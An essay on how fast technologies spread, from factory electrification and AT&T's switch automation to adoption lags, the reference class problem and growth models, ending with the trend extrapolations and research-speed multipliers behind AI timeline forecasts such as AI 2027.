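Factory electrification depended on thousands of separate firms, along with power companies and machine makers. The American telephone company AT&T is a useful test of whether a single large company with plenty of money and engineers would adopt a new technology faster. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the company in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024).

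Early telephone calls went through operators, who connected two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and a small exchange in Indiana was using his system by the following year. AT&T had a strong incentive to automate, since operators at one time made up more than half of its workforce. The work also became more complicated as the network grew, because 100 subscribers form 4,950 possible pairs of callers and 10,000 form about 50 million.

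Even so, AT&T did not begin to convert its exchanges until 1919. It automated more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, and converted its last manual exchange in 1978, when the technology was almost ninety years old.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to how much AT&T's business depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators helped callers who didn't know a number and recorded billing details. A mechanical switch could do neither of these other jobs by itself. AT&T had to put dials on its customers' telephones, assign numbers that people could dial, change its directories and billing, and adapt the switches to cities with many exchanges. Automation was also profitable at first only in larger markets, and spread to smaller ones as costs fell and demand grew.

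AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and some independent telephone companies adopted automatic switches well before it did. A firm with more competitors might have moved sooner. But AT&T knew about the switches and could afford them, so it is hard to attribute slow diffusion entirely to ignorance or lack of money.

### What caused the delays

**Sunk equipment.** Few manufacturers would write off machinery that still worked. Suppose an old steam-powered factory makes a product for $9 a unit in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory can make it for $7, but its owner must also recover $3 a unit in construction costs. The steam factory's owner does better to keep it. Someone who owns neither would build the electric one, because a new steam factory would also have construction costs to recover. Electrification therefore went fastest where firms were building new plants. Some old plants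 still drove their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

**Complementary investment.** Electric motors were of limited use until other companies made machines to suit them and power was available to run them. In 1901 machine-tool makers generally did not design their tools to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Factories also needed electricity. In 1909 they generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, which small firms often could not afford to do. By 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57% of motor capacity.

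The cost of the motors was another obstacle. Under group drive, one motor could be sized for the average demand of the group, because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Under unit drive, each motor had to meet the maximum demand of its own machine, and Devine reports that total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large as under group drive.

**Reorganisation.** Unit drive let a factory put its machines in a better order, but somebody had to work out that order and move them. The most efficient layouts were often on a single storey, which an old multi-storey mill could not provide. AT&T's difficulties were also mostly with reorganisation. The main difficulty is often the disruption to a business that has to keep operating during the change.

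**Skills.** David argued in 1990 that the new designs required experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, who learned the details by building many different plants. Their numbers could grow only as fast as firms commissioned plants. Power companies supplied some of the expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. David and Wright suggest that employers also increasingly wanted factory workers who could read, calculate and learn a succession of new routines. American high schools were producing many more such workers by the 1920s.

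A lack of common standards can slow adoption. Early motors ran on direct current. Alternating current was easier to transmit over long distances and its motors were cheaper and simpler, but their speed was hard to vary. For a time, the right motor depended on the local power supply and on what each machine had to do. The choice became easier as power companies settled on alternating current and factories adopted specialised machines that needed a narrower range of speeds. Grocers' barcode scanners likewise depended on manufacturers using a common code.

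Laws can hold a technology back for decades, and changing them can let it spread quickly. Electricity became cheaper partly because regulation changed. In the United States, control of power companies moved largely from individual towns to states, which made it easier to build regional networks. Britain had many small suppliers, and Parliament did not create the Central Electricity Board until 1926. The Board then built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933.

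According to David, the inflation-adjusted price of electric power in the United States fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At these rates, power in 1920 cost less than a fifth of what it had in 1892, and most of the fall came after the first twenty years of factory electrification. Large steam turbines helped lower the price, but a turbine is profitable only if there are enough customers to use its output. Power companies therefore needed factories to convert to electricity before they could offer prices low enough to persuade factories to convert.

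Because these causes depended on one another, it is difficult to say how many years each added to the delay. A factory owner in 1905 might have faced expensive power, unsuitable machine tools and a building designed for shafts. Removing one of these obstacles would have helped only a little, but by the 1920s most of them had eased together. This is partly why the delay was long and the growth that followed was fast.

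### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay before a technology raises productivity may be a measurement error. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology invest heavily in new processes, training and software, and that national statistics miss much of this investment.

Imagine a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around new computers for a year, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, because they count the ten workers' time but not the new process those workers created. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Recorded productivity rises by 22%, which is too high, because part of the increase is the return on the previous year's uncounted investment. A graph of the measurement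 error first dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this reasoning to American data. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures. If they are right, the statistics considerably understated computers' contribution, although firms still had to reorganise.

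Factory output per unit of capital followed the same pattern, falling until 1919 and then recovering, but the decline began before electricity could have caused it. The index had already fallen from 100 to 70 by 1899, when electricity supplied under 5% of factory drive. Electrification may have contributed to the later decline, because factories that used group drive often kept their old shafts and engines, which added to their capital without adding much to output.

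The J-curve is also hard to test while a technology is new, because a firm building something valuable and a firm wasting money on a fad can both report low productivity for several years. David himself warned that the gains from a new general-purpose technology are not assured, and that firms may spend heavily on approaches they later abandon.

### How long technologies took to reach other countries

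Two American cases are not enough for a base rate. The largest body of evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies came from fields such as transport, telecommunications, information technology, health care and steel production, according to McCune (2008), in *Technology Adoption*. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

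In this research, an adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Records of the first use are often missing, so the economists infer the arrival date from later growth in use. When they plot a technology's use over time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape but start at different dates and rise to different heights. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a paper by Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies, treats a shift to the right as a longer adoption lag and a lower curve as less intensive use.

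A country can adopt a technology soon after its invention and still make little use of it. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and renewable energy. It found an average adoption lag of 41 years and that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

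Comin and Mestieri's estimates of the average adoption lag range from about 120 years for spinning machinery to about 7 for the internet. Some of this decline could come from when the records end. If a technology appeared in 1980 and the records stop in 2000, the longest lag they can show is twenty years. But other measures also point to faster diffusion. Comin and colleagues found that lagging countries caught up with leading ones three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

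### Can these delays serve as a base rate?

The measured length of a delay depends on the starting date. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery reached half in about 1918. That was 35 years after the first motor in a factory, but only 26 years after Westinghouse began selling alternating-current motors, and about 15 years after engineers had all the main components of a universal supply system. Each starting date is defensible. Anyone comparing AI with electricity must also choose a starting date for AI, such as the first neural networks in the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

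The evidence also suffers from selection bias. Data on "major" technologies leave out those that never became major, so they contain little information about whether a new technology will succeed. They are more useful for estimating how long a successful one will take. A forecaster who relies on the famous case studies of electricity and AT&T starts with examples chosen for their slowness. David chose electricity to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity, and AT&T interests economists partly because its automation took so long.

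The 45-year average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, and most of the technologies began in rich ones. It therefore does not measure how long a typical firm takes to adopt a new technology. In related work, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended mainly on a country's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had already adopted earlier technologies. Most of the long lags reflect how long technologies took to reach countries without these advantages, so they are poor evidence of how quickly a leading American company will use a technology invented in the United States.

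Countries that adopt a technology late can also spread it quickly. Britain built its electricity networks later than the United States, but by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright say this was because British firms could adopt a well-developed system without repeating the Americans' mistakes.

Leading firms adopted electric drive much earlier than average. General Electric was running group drive at Schenectady by 1892, nine years after the first factory motor, and in 1901 the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. Manufacturing as a whole did not see a comparable benefit for another twenty years. Forecasts should therefore allow far less time for the most advanced firms to put a new technology to use than for it to raise productivity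 across an economy.

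## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

No set of past cases resembles AI closely enough to settle how fast it will change the world. If AI spreads as electricity did, it will take decades to transform the economy. If it spreads like social media, a large share of the world will be using it within a few years. The long history of economic growth suggests that the world economy could come to double in a few years or even a few weeks. Anyone who forecasts AI's effects from past cases has to choose among these comparisons, and the choice largely determines the forecast.

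### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. For example, based on Flyvbjerg's figures for rail projects, Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram needed a budget of £400 million for an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun. His figures for roads would have given £337 million.

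The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed judging a case by the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That often helps, but a case can belong to two narrow classes whose statistics support opposite predictions. For example, smokers die younger than average and marathon runners die older. If nobody has collected figures on marathon runners who smoke, Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which class to use for such a runner. AI presents a similar problem. It is a general-purpose technology, people get it as software on devices they already own, and it can do some of the research that improves it. There are statistics on technologies with each of the first two features, but no earlier technology had all three.

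Many philosophers had treated this as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that most other accounts of probability face a version of it too. Someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of confidence still has to decide which facts about the case should set that confidence. He suggests that stating every probability relative to a class, as in "the chance of an overrun, given that this is a railway", removes part of the problem. But he concedes that we still have to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

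*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when people make many predictions at once, statistical tools can keep the problem of choosing which past cases to compare with small, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. A transport ministry with hundreds of projects can find out which grouping gives the best budgets, but forecasters can't test groupings this way for AI because there aren't hundreds of AI transitions.

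### Earlier technologies and earlier predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the personal computer. After the first factory motor, electricity took about 35 years to drive half of American factory machinery. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would reach a similar point around 2057.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, prefers to compare AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread within years. Facebook opened in 2004 and took eight years to reach a billion monthly users. ChatGPT will have been out for eight years in 2030.

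Both comparisons could be right, because they concern different events. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Consumer software is a reasonable comparison for predicting how many people will use AI at all, but a poor one for predicting how soon firms will reorganise around it.

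oliviahelens also has a deeper objection to the comparison with electricity. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, but AI can do the thinking itself, so it may not belong in any existing class. She adds that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and little about the technology they are adopting. That is a good reason not to infer from slow adoption that AI is weak. But a forecast of AI's economic effects does depend on institutions, and many of the same ones are still in place.

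Past predictions of human-level AI form a separate class of cases. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Sarma and colleagues describe an analysis of many such predictions, which found that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though the dataset was small.

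Early optimists about AI were sometimes wrong only about the date, which weakens the case for distrusting people who say that human-level AI is near. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sceptics had a mixed record on chess too. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won by only four to two, and lost the rematch a year later.

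Recent forecasts also no longer fit the pattern of a date that stays about twenty years away. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2070, fifty years ahead. By early 2026, it was about 2033, seven years ahead. Metaculus uses an easier definition of AGI than many surveys do, so the change over time means more than the date itself. The forecasters could still be wrong.

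### Counting the years without success

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, is titled *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. It estimates how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew how long researchers had tried and failed to build it, and how similar efforts had gone, but knew little about the state of AI. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior.

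The simplest method is a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose an attempt has the same chance of success every time, but we have no idea what that chance is. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule puts the probability of success on the next attempt at

1 / (n + 2)

Count each year since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, as one attempt. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66, or about 1.5%. To forecast further ahead, we multiply together the chances of failing in each year. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of failing in all of the next m years is

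(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For the 80 years from 2020 to 2100, this is 65/145, or 45%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2100.

Davidson identifies "severe problems" with this calculation in his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, on the Open Philanthropy website. Before any attempts have been made (n = 0), the rule gives the first one a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given even odds of AGI within a year and a 98.5% chance by 2020. Davidson also says that the length of an attempt matters a great deal at the start. If each day counts as an attempt, the chance of success in the first year rises to 99.7%.

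Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible probability for the first attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to his method by a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that he keeps the idea of a constant but unknown chance of success each year. In the simplest version, if the chance in the first year was 1 in N, the chance after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2100, given none by 2020, is 18%. Davidson's central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5 to 35%. He also considers growth in the number of AI researchers and in computing power, which makes early success more likely because more work goes into each year.

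The forecast depends heavily on N, and the number of years without AGI does little to determine N. Davidson chose his inputs using common sense and several reference classes of past research and invention. Even among his list of some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress, which left out the many projects that failed, the average milestone took more than fifty years. That is a good argument against giving AGI a 50% chance in 1956, but it is little help in choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

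The method also leaves out most of what people have learned by watching AI improve. A forecaster in 2026 can start with a prior of 20% but has a lot of evidence to update it with.

### Two histories of economic growth

The classes so far mostly suggest delay, but the longest historical record, that of economic growth, suggests the opposite. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes two readings of this record. Growth may have been speeding up continuously, or it may have jumped from one steady rate to another when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. On the second reading, another jump might be possible.

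Hanson developed the second reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In the 2000 revision, he fitted curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. His preferred model has three "growth modes", each with its own doubling time. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, although Hanson thought the world was still moving gradually into it.

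The economy therefore grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson asked what would happen after another jump of similar size. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would fall to 2.3 weeks if growth became 144 times as fast, and to 1.3 weeks if it became 246 times as fast. He concluded that the world economy might start growing this fast within the next century, perhaps because computers would replace most human labour.

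Hanson says this follows if the next jump resembles the earlier ones, and an abstract of another version says only that the record "weakly suggests" it. His date is especially uncertain. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used a different model and put the start of very fast growth about 150 years away.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) develops the first reading, in which growth speeds up continuously. It estimates that world output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, to about $74 trillion in 2019. Over most of that time, the world economy grew faster as it got larger.

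If this pattern continued exactly, output would become infinite on a definite date. For example, if each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, all future doublings together take only 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 times as long as the first of them. Roodman added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars, but in the fitted model an explosion was still almost certain. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

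Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman infers that the model must fail somewhere. He thinks the pattern could still continue far enough to produce an enormous economic boom, with AI as the most plausible cause. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up to the model, the boom turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable.

Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls his model an outside view. He contrasts it with a reasonable inside view, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with richer ones. This reverses the usual roles in the AI debate, since here the long historical record suggests an explosion in growth while the details of the present suggest slow growth.

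The table shows how far apart the classes are.

| Reference class | Past record | Implication for AI | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity took 35 years to drive half of factory machinery | A similar point in 2057, counting from ChatGPT | Economic change |
| Consumer software | Facebook reached a billion users in eight years | Very wide use by about 2030 | Adoption |
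| Predictions of human-level AI | Simon's deadline passed in 1985 | Later than confident forecasters expect | Capability |
| Years of AI research, using Laplace's rule | 64 years without AGI by 2020 | 55% chance of AGI by 2100 | Capability |
| Years of AI research, using Davidson's method | The same 64 years, plus the record of other research | 20% chance of AGI by 2100 | Capability |
| Hanson's growth modes | Two jumps, each more than a hundredfold | Output doubling every one to three weeks, perhaps this century | Economic change |
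| Roodman's accelerating growth | Growth rises with the size of the economy | Explosive growth around 2047 | Economic change |

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate capability from economic change. AI could be very widely used by 2030 even if the economy isn't reorganised around it until 2057. But when we use electricity and the two growth models to answer nearly the same question, we still get completely different answers.

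### What made growth accelerate?

The growth models are more useful if we know what caused the past acceleration and whether AI would have the same effect. Roodman illustrates the usual explanation with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

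In this example, technology and everything else improve faster when there is more output to spend on them. For most of history, population growth was probably the link. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. Davidson's later report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy explains that this loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, which would account for the fairly steady growth of the past century. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the most plausible theories of this kind do not predict any acceleration since 1880, because new ideas get harder to find and population has not grown fast enough to compensate.

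AI could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and research. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, a richer economy can build more of them without waiting for people to be born and grow up. The growth record would then be relevant to AI again. But a forecast that uses the record this way, though it looks like an outside view, depends on an inside view of what AI will be able to do. The history of farming and industry contains no evidence about that.

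Economists also disagree about whether the repaired loop would produce explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the result depends on a "knife edge." In the simplest models, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, where capital includes AI workers. Growth keeps accelerating if α is above 1 but eventually slows if α is even slightly below 1.

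This objection is strong against forecasts of infinite output but weaker against forecasts of a boom. If α is 0.9, the growth rate falls by only about a fifth each time capital increases tenfold, so an economy growing at 30% a year would still grow at about 24% after one such increase. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. It says that high confidence in such growth "seems unwarranted", partly because the models have only worked in economies that grew much more slowly.

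### The argument over method

Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had disagreed about the outside view in 2005, argued about it at greater length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Neither thought AI would change the world slowly. Hanson used his growth modes to predict a sudden acceleration of the whole economy, in which no single project got far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. He argued that farming and industry were poor guides because the human brain had stayed much the same through both transitions, whereas AI would change the intelligence doing the inventing.

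Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". One person compares AI to the industrial revolution, another compares it to earlier software, and each treats their own comparison as the scientific one. Yudkowsky proposed that if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not claim the authority of the outside view. He pointed out that the experiments supporting the outside view mostly concern cases that obviously belong together, such as one person's successive deadlines.

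The test is useful but hard to apply, because we have to decide which differences count. Railways, vaccines and telephones are very different technologies, but the way firms and governments decide to pay for them differs much less. A forecaster interested in budgets could therefore reasonably group them together, even though an engineer would not.

Kokotajlo went further in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had written favourably about the tournament evidence two years earlier, but now thought that the phrase was doing more harm than good, and asked people to stop using it. He had heard people apply it to all of the following:

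- forecasting from a reference class
- extending a trend
- combining several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to surveys, markets or conventional wisdom
- doubting a claim because it sounds weird
- starting from a prior, even one based only on intuition
- a particular model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which other people called an inside view

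Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved reference classes. He did not object to any of the methods people used the term for, in the right place, but he complained that people borrowed the good reputation of reference classes for all the others. Flyvbjerg calculated his uplift for roads from 172 finished projects. Someone who doubles an AI forecast because "things always take longer than people expect" has no such data, but can also call the adjustment an outside view.

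Later reviews of the post on the website LessWrong were divided. One reviewer argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that it is enough to ask them what they mean. Another agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had made the argument sound stronger than it was. This reviewer still found the terms "inside view" and "outside view" helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms.

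I think Kokotajlo's advice is worth following whenever the label is doing any work in an argument.

Defenders of reference classes have a good reply to the complaint about tennis, which is that the method can be useful even when there are many possible classes. Participants in forecasting tournaments also had to choose among classes. A forecaster asked whether a president would lose office within a year could look at all presidents in the region, all those facing mass protests, or all those in their second term. Nobody had a rule for choosing, yet the use of comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

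But many of the classes in the tournaments contained dozens of cases, so choosing a different class may often have led to a similar estimate. For AI, the candidate classes lead to estimates that differ by decades.

### Four tests for a reference class

We can do better than choosing a class of past cases by intuition. A good class should contain enough cases to show how widely the outcomes vary. The causes of the past outcomes should also be at work in the new case. The forecaster should choose the class before seeing what it implies. Finally, forecasts based on the class should have been accurate for cases that nobody used in building it.

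Flyvbjerg's transport projects do well on all four tests. He had data on many projects, the causes of overruns recur, the British government adopted his method before it knew how later projects would turn out, and those later projects' budgets were fairly accurate on average. As a comparison for Covid-19 vaccines, vaccines developed before 2020 would have failed the test of shared causes, because most of the usual delays did not apply to Covid-19. These examples helped suggest the tests, so they are only weak evidence that the tests work.

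No class in the table passes all four tests. General-purpose technologies come closest to doing so when used to predict economic change. Economists have data on the spread of dozens of technologies, although only a few were general-purpose. Firms adopting AI still have to retrain people and reorganise work, unless AI becomes able to do much of that itself. Paul David had also drawn attention to electricity by 1990, long before the current argument about AI.

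His comparison implied that the large gains from computers were still to come, and American productivity growth did rise sharply in the second half of the 1990s. The length of the delay is much harder to predict. On average, technologies took 45 years to reach a typical country, but the internet took about seven. Past technologies are therefore good evidence that AI's economic effects will lag behind its capability, but poor evidence that the lag will last 35 years.

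**Consumer software** offers many cases, but people remember Facebook and forget the social networks that closed. Consumer software and AI products can both spread quickly because a new product can reach millions of devices at once. Past consumer software is therefore a good guide to how fast a successful AI product can find users, but it provides almost no information about how much work those users will hand over.

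**Past predictions of human-level AI** are a weak comparison because they are rarely chosen without regard to how they turned out. People usually cite Simon and Minsky because they were wrong. It is also unclear whether the causes of their errors apply today, since Simon had a few impressive programs to go on, whereas forecasters now have years of measurements. Always betting against human-level AI would have been right every year so far, but it would be wrong in the year human-level AI arrives, when being right matters most. These past predictions justify a wider range of dates, but they cannot show that any particular forecast is wrong.

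Davidson is open about how he chose the inputs to his priors, and he sometimes adjusted them when they implied a probability of AGI that seemed unreasonable. That is sensible when the data are thin, but it means he did not choose the reference class entirely in advance. His formula could be tested on other long research efforts, but there is no held-out case for AGI, so direct evidence about AI should be able to move a forecaster a long way from his 20% prior.

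**Economic growth.** Hanson's reference class contains only two jumps in the human economy, and the early data are very rough. Roodman quotes the historians behind many of the population figures, who half-jokingly admit that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky".

Hanson's models have a mixed record on data they weren't fitted to. Using only data up to 1900, one model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth. For the period after he wrote, 2000 to 2019, his preferred model implies that world output would grow about 2.7-fold, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled.

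Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before each date and predicting the next figure. Actual growth was well above the typical prediction in the nineteenth century and has been below it since 1990. An earlier model of the same kind failed completely. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the trend in world population and found, with some humour, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

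## How are detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress built?

Most detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress have two parts. Forecasters first extend trends from years of test results to estimate when AI will be able to do most of the work of AI research. They then estimate how much faster research would go with that help, and how soon it would lead to AI far more capable than people. This second part depends mostly on judgement about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

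The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. In early 2027, OpenBrain's AI becomes better at coding than the company's best engineers. By the end of the year, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, also published the calculations behind the story. A timelines model estimates when AI will automate coding, and a takeoff model estimates how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

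*AI 2027* presents 2027 as one of the likelier years for this to happen, but far from certain. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, already had a median of 2028 when it appeared.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The timelines model starts from a trend that METR, a nonprofit, measures by testing AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. It then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each system, showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon is in human working time, so an AI system with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

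GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14.5 hours in February 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled nearly fifteen times in seven years.

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. In 2026 it published a revised test that added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, the revised figures show growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, or one doubling every three to four months. The post attributes part of this growth to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing it this fast once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budget.

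The horizon is much shorter for reliable work. Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 14.5 hours, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about one hour. The 14.5-hour estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable system.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. They come with clear instructions, a computer can usually score the result, and everything the worker needs is in one place. Few involve negotiating with colleagues, working out what a customer wants or navigating software that a company has built up over ten years. A system with a one-month time horizon could therefore still be unable to replace an employee for that long.

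### From task length to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time and a threshold. Suppose AI could automate coding once its time horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 14.5 hours in February 2026 would take just over seven doublings. AI would get there in the spring of 2028 if the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every seven months. If the threshold were ten working years, the dates would be the spring of 2029 and early 2032. METR's data help estimate the doubling time, but nobody has measured what time horizon AI would need to automate coding.

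*AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast* applies this method to a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast uses ranges for the inputs instead of single numbers. It also gives substantial weight to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that trend, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as in Roodman's model of economic growth, after ten times the length of the first doubling.

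In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that concentrated on this accelerating curve. Oddly, the curve's starting point has little effect on the forecast date. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon needs about 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to 2,000 hours, and about 43 months if it starts from 15 seconds. Starting with a horizon one-sixtieth as long therefore adds only six months, compared with about 30 months on a steady trend with five-month doublings. The choice of an accelerating curve largely determines the date, whatever AI can do today. titotal thought the model's authors had too little evidence for a choice with such large consequences.

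The authors accepted several of titotal's criticisms. They apologised for posting a graph on social media that did not closely represent their model's typical output, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They still consider the curve possible, and there is a reasonable argument for it. People who can do a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so at some point longer tasks should stop being harder for AI too. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

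The timelines model has a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". The authors first forecast when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They then added time for each difference between a benchmark and an engineer's real job, such as the need to work in a large codebase or without a quick score showing whether an idea is good. titotal's analysis persuaded them that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

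This second method gave a median date for the superhuman coder of 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with those of his co-author Nikola Jurkovic, and 2032 with those of the forecasting company FutureSearch. The range around each median started in 2025 or 2026 and ran to 2044 or later. The forecasters used the same model and could see the same test results, so most of the five-year spread in the medians came from their different judgements of how long the gaps would take to close.

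### How multipliers turn years into months

The takeoff model starts where the timelines model ends, with a superhuman coder. The next milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the work of the best human AI researchers, a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any of them, and finally superintelligence. Each milestone has an estimated multiplier for how much AI would speed up research. A multiplier of 5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would have in five months without AI. The estimates are 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

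They also estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI's help. The table uses round numbers close to theirs.

| Step | Time without AI | Research speed during the step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | Rises from 5 to 25 times | About 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 20 years | Rises from 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
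| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 100 years | Rises from 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

At a constant five times normal speed, the first step would take four years divided by five, or nearly ten months. It takes about half as long because the AI keeps improving along the way. If the speed rises from a to b by the same percentage with each equal amount of progress, a step that would take T years without AI takes

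T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

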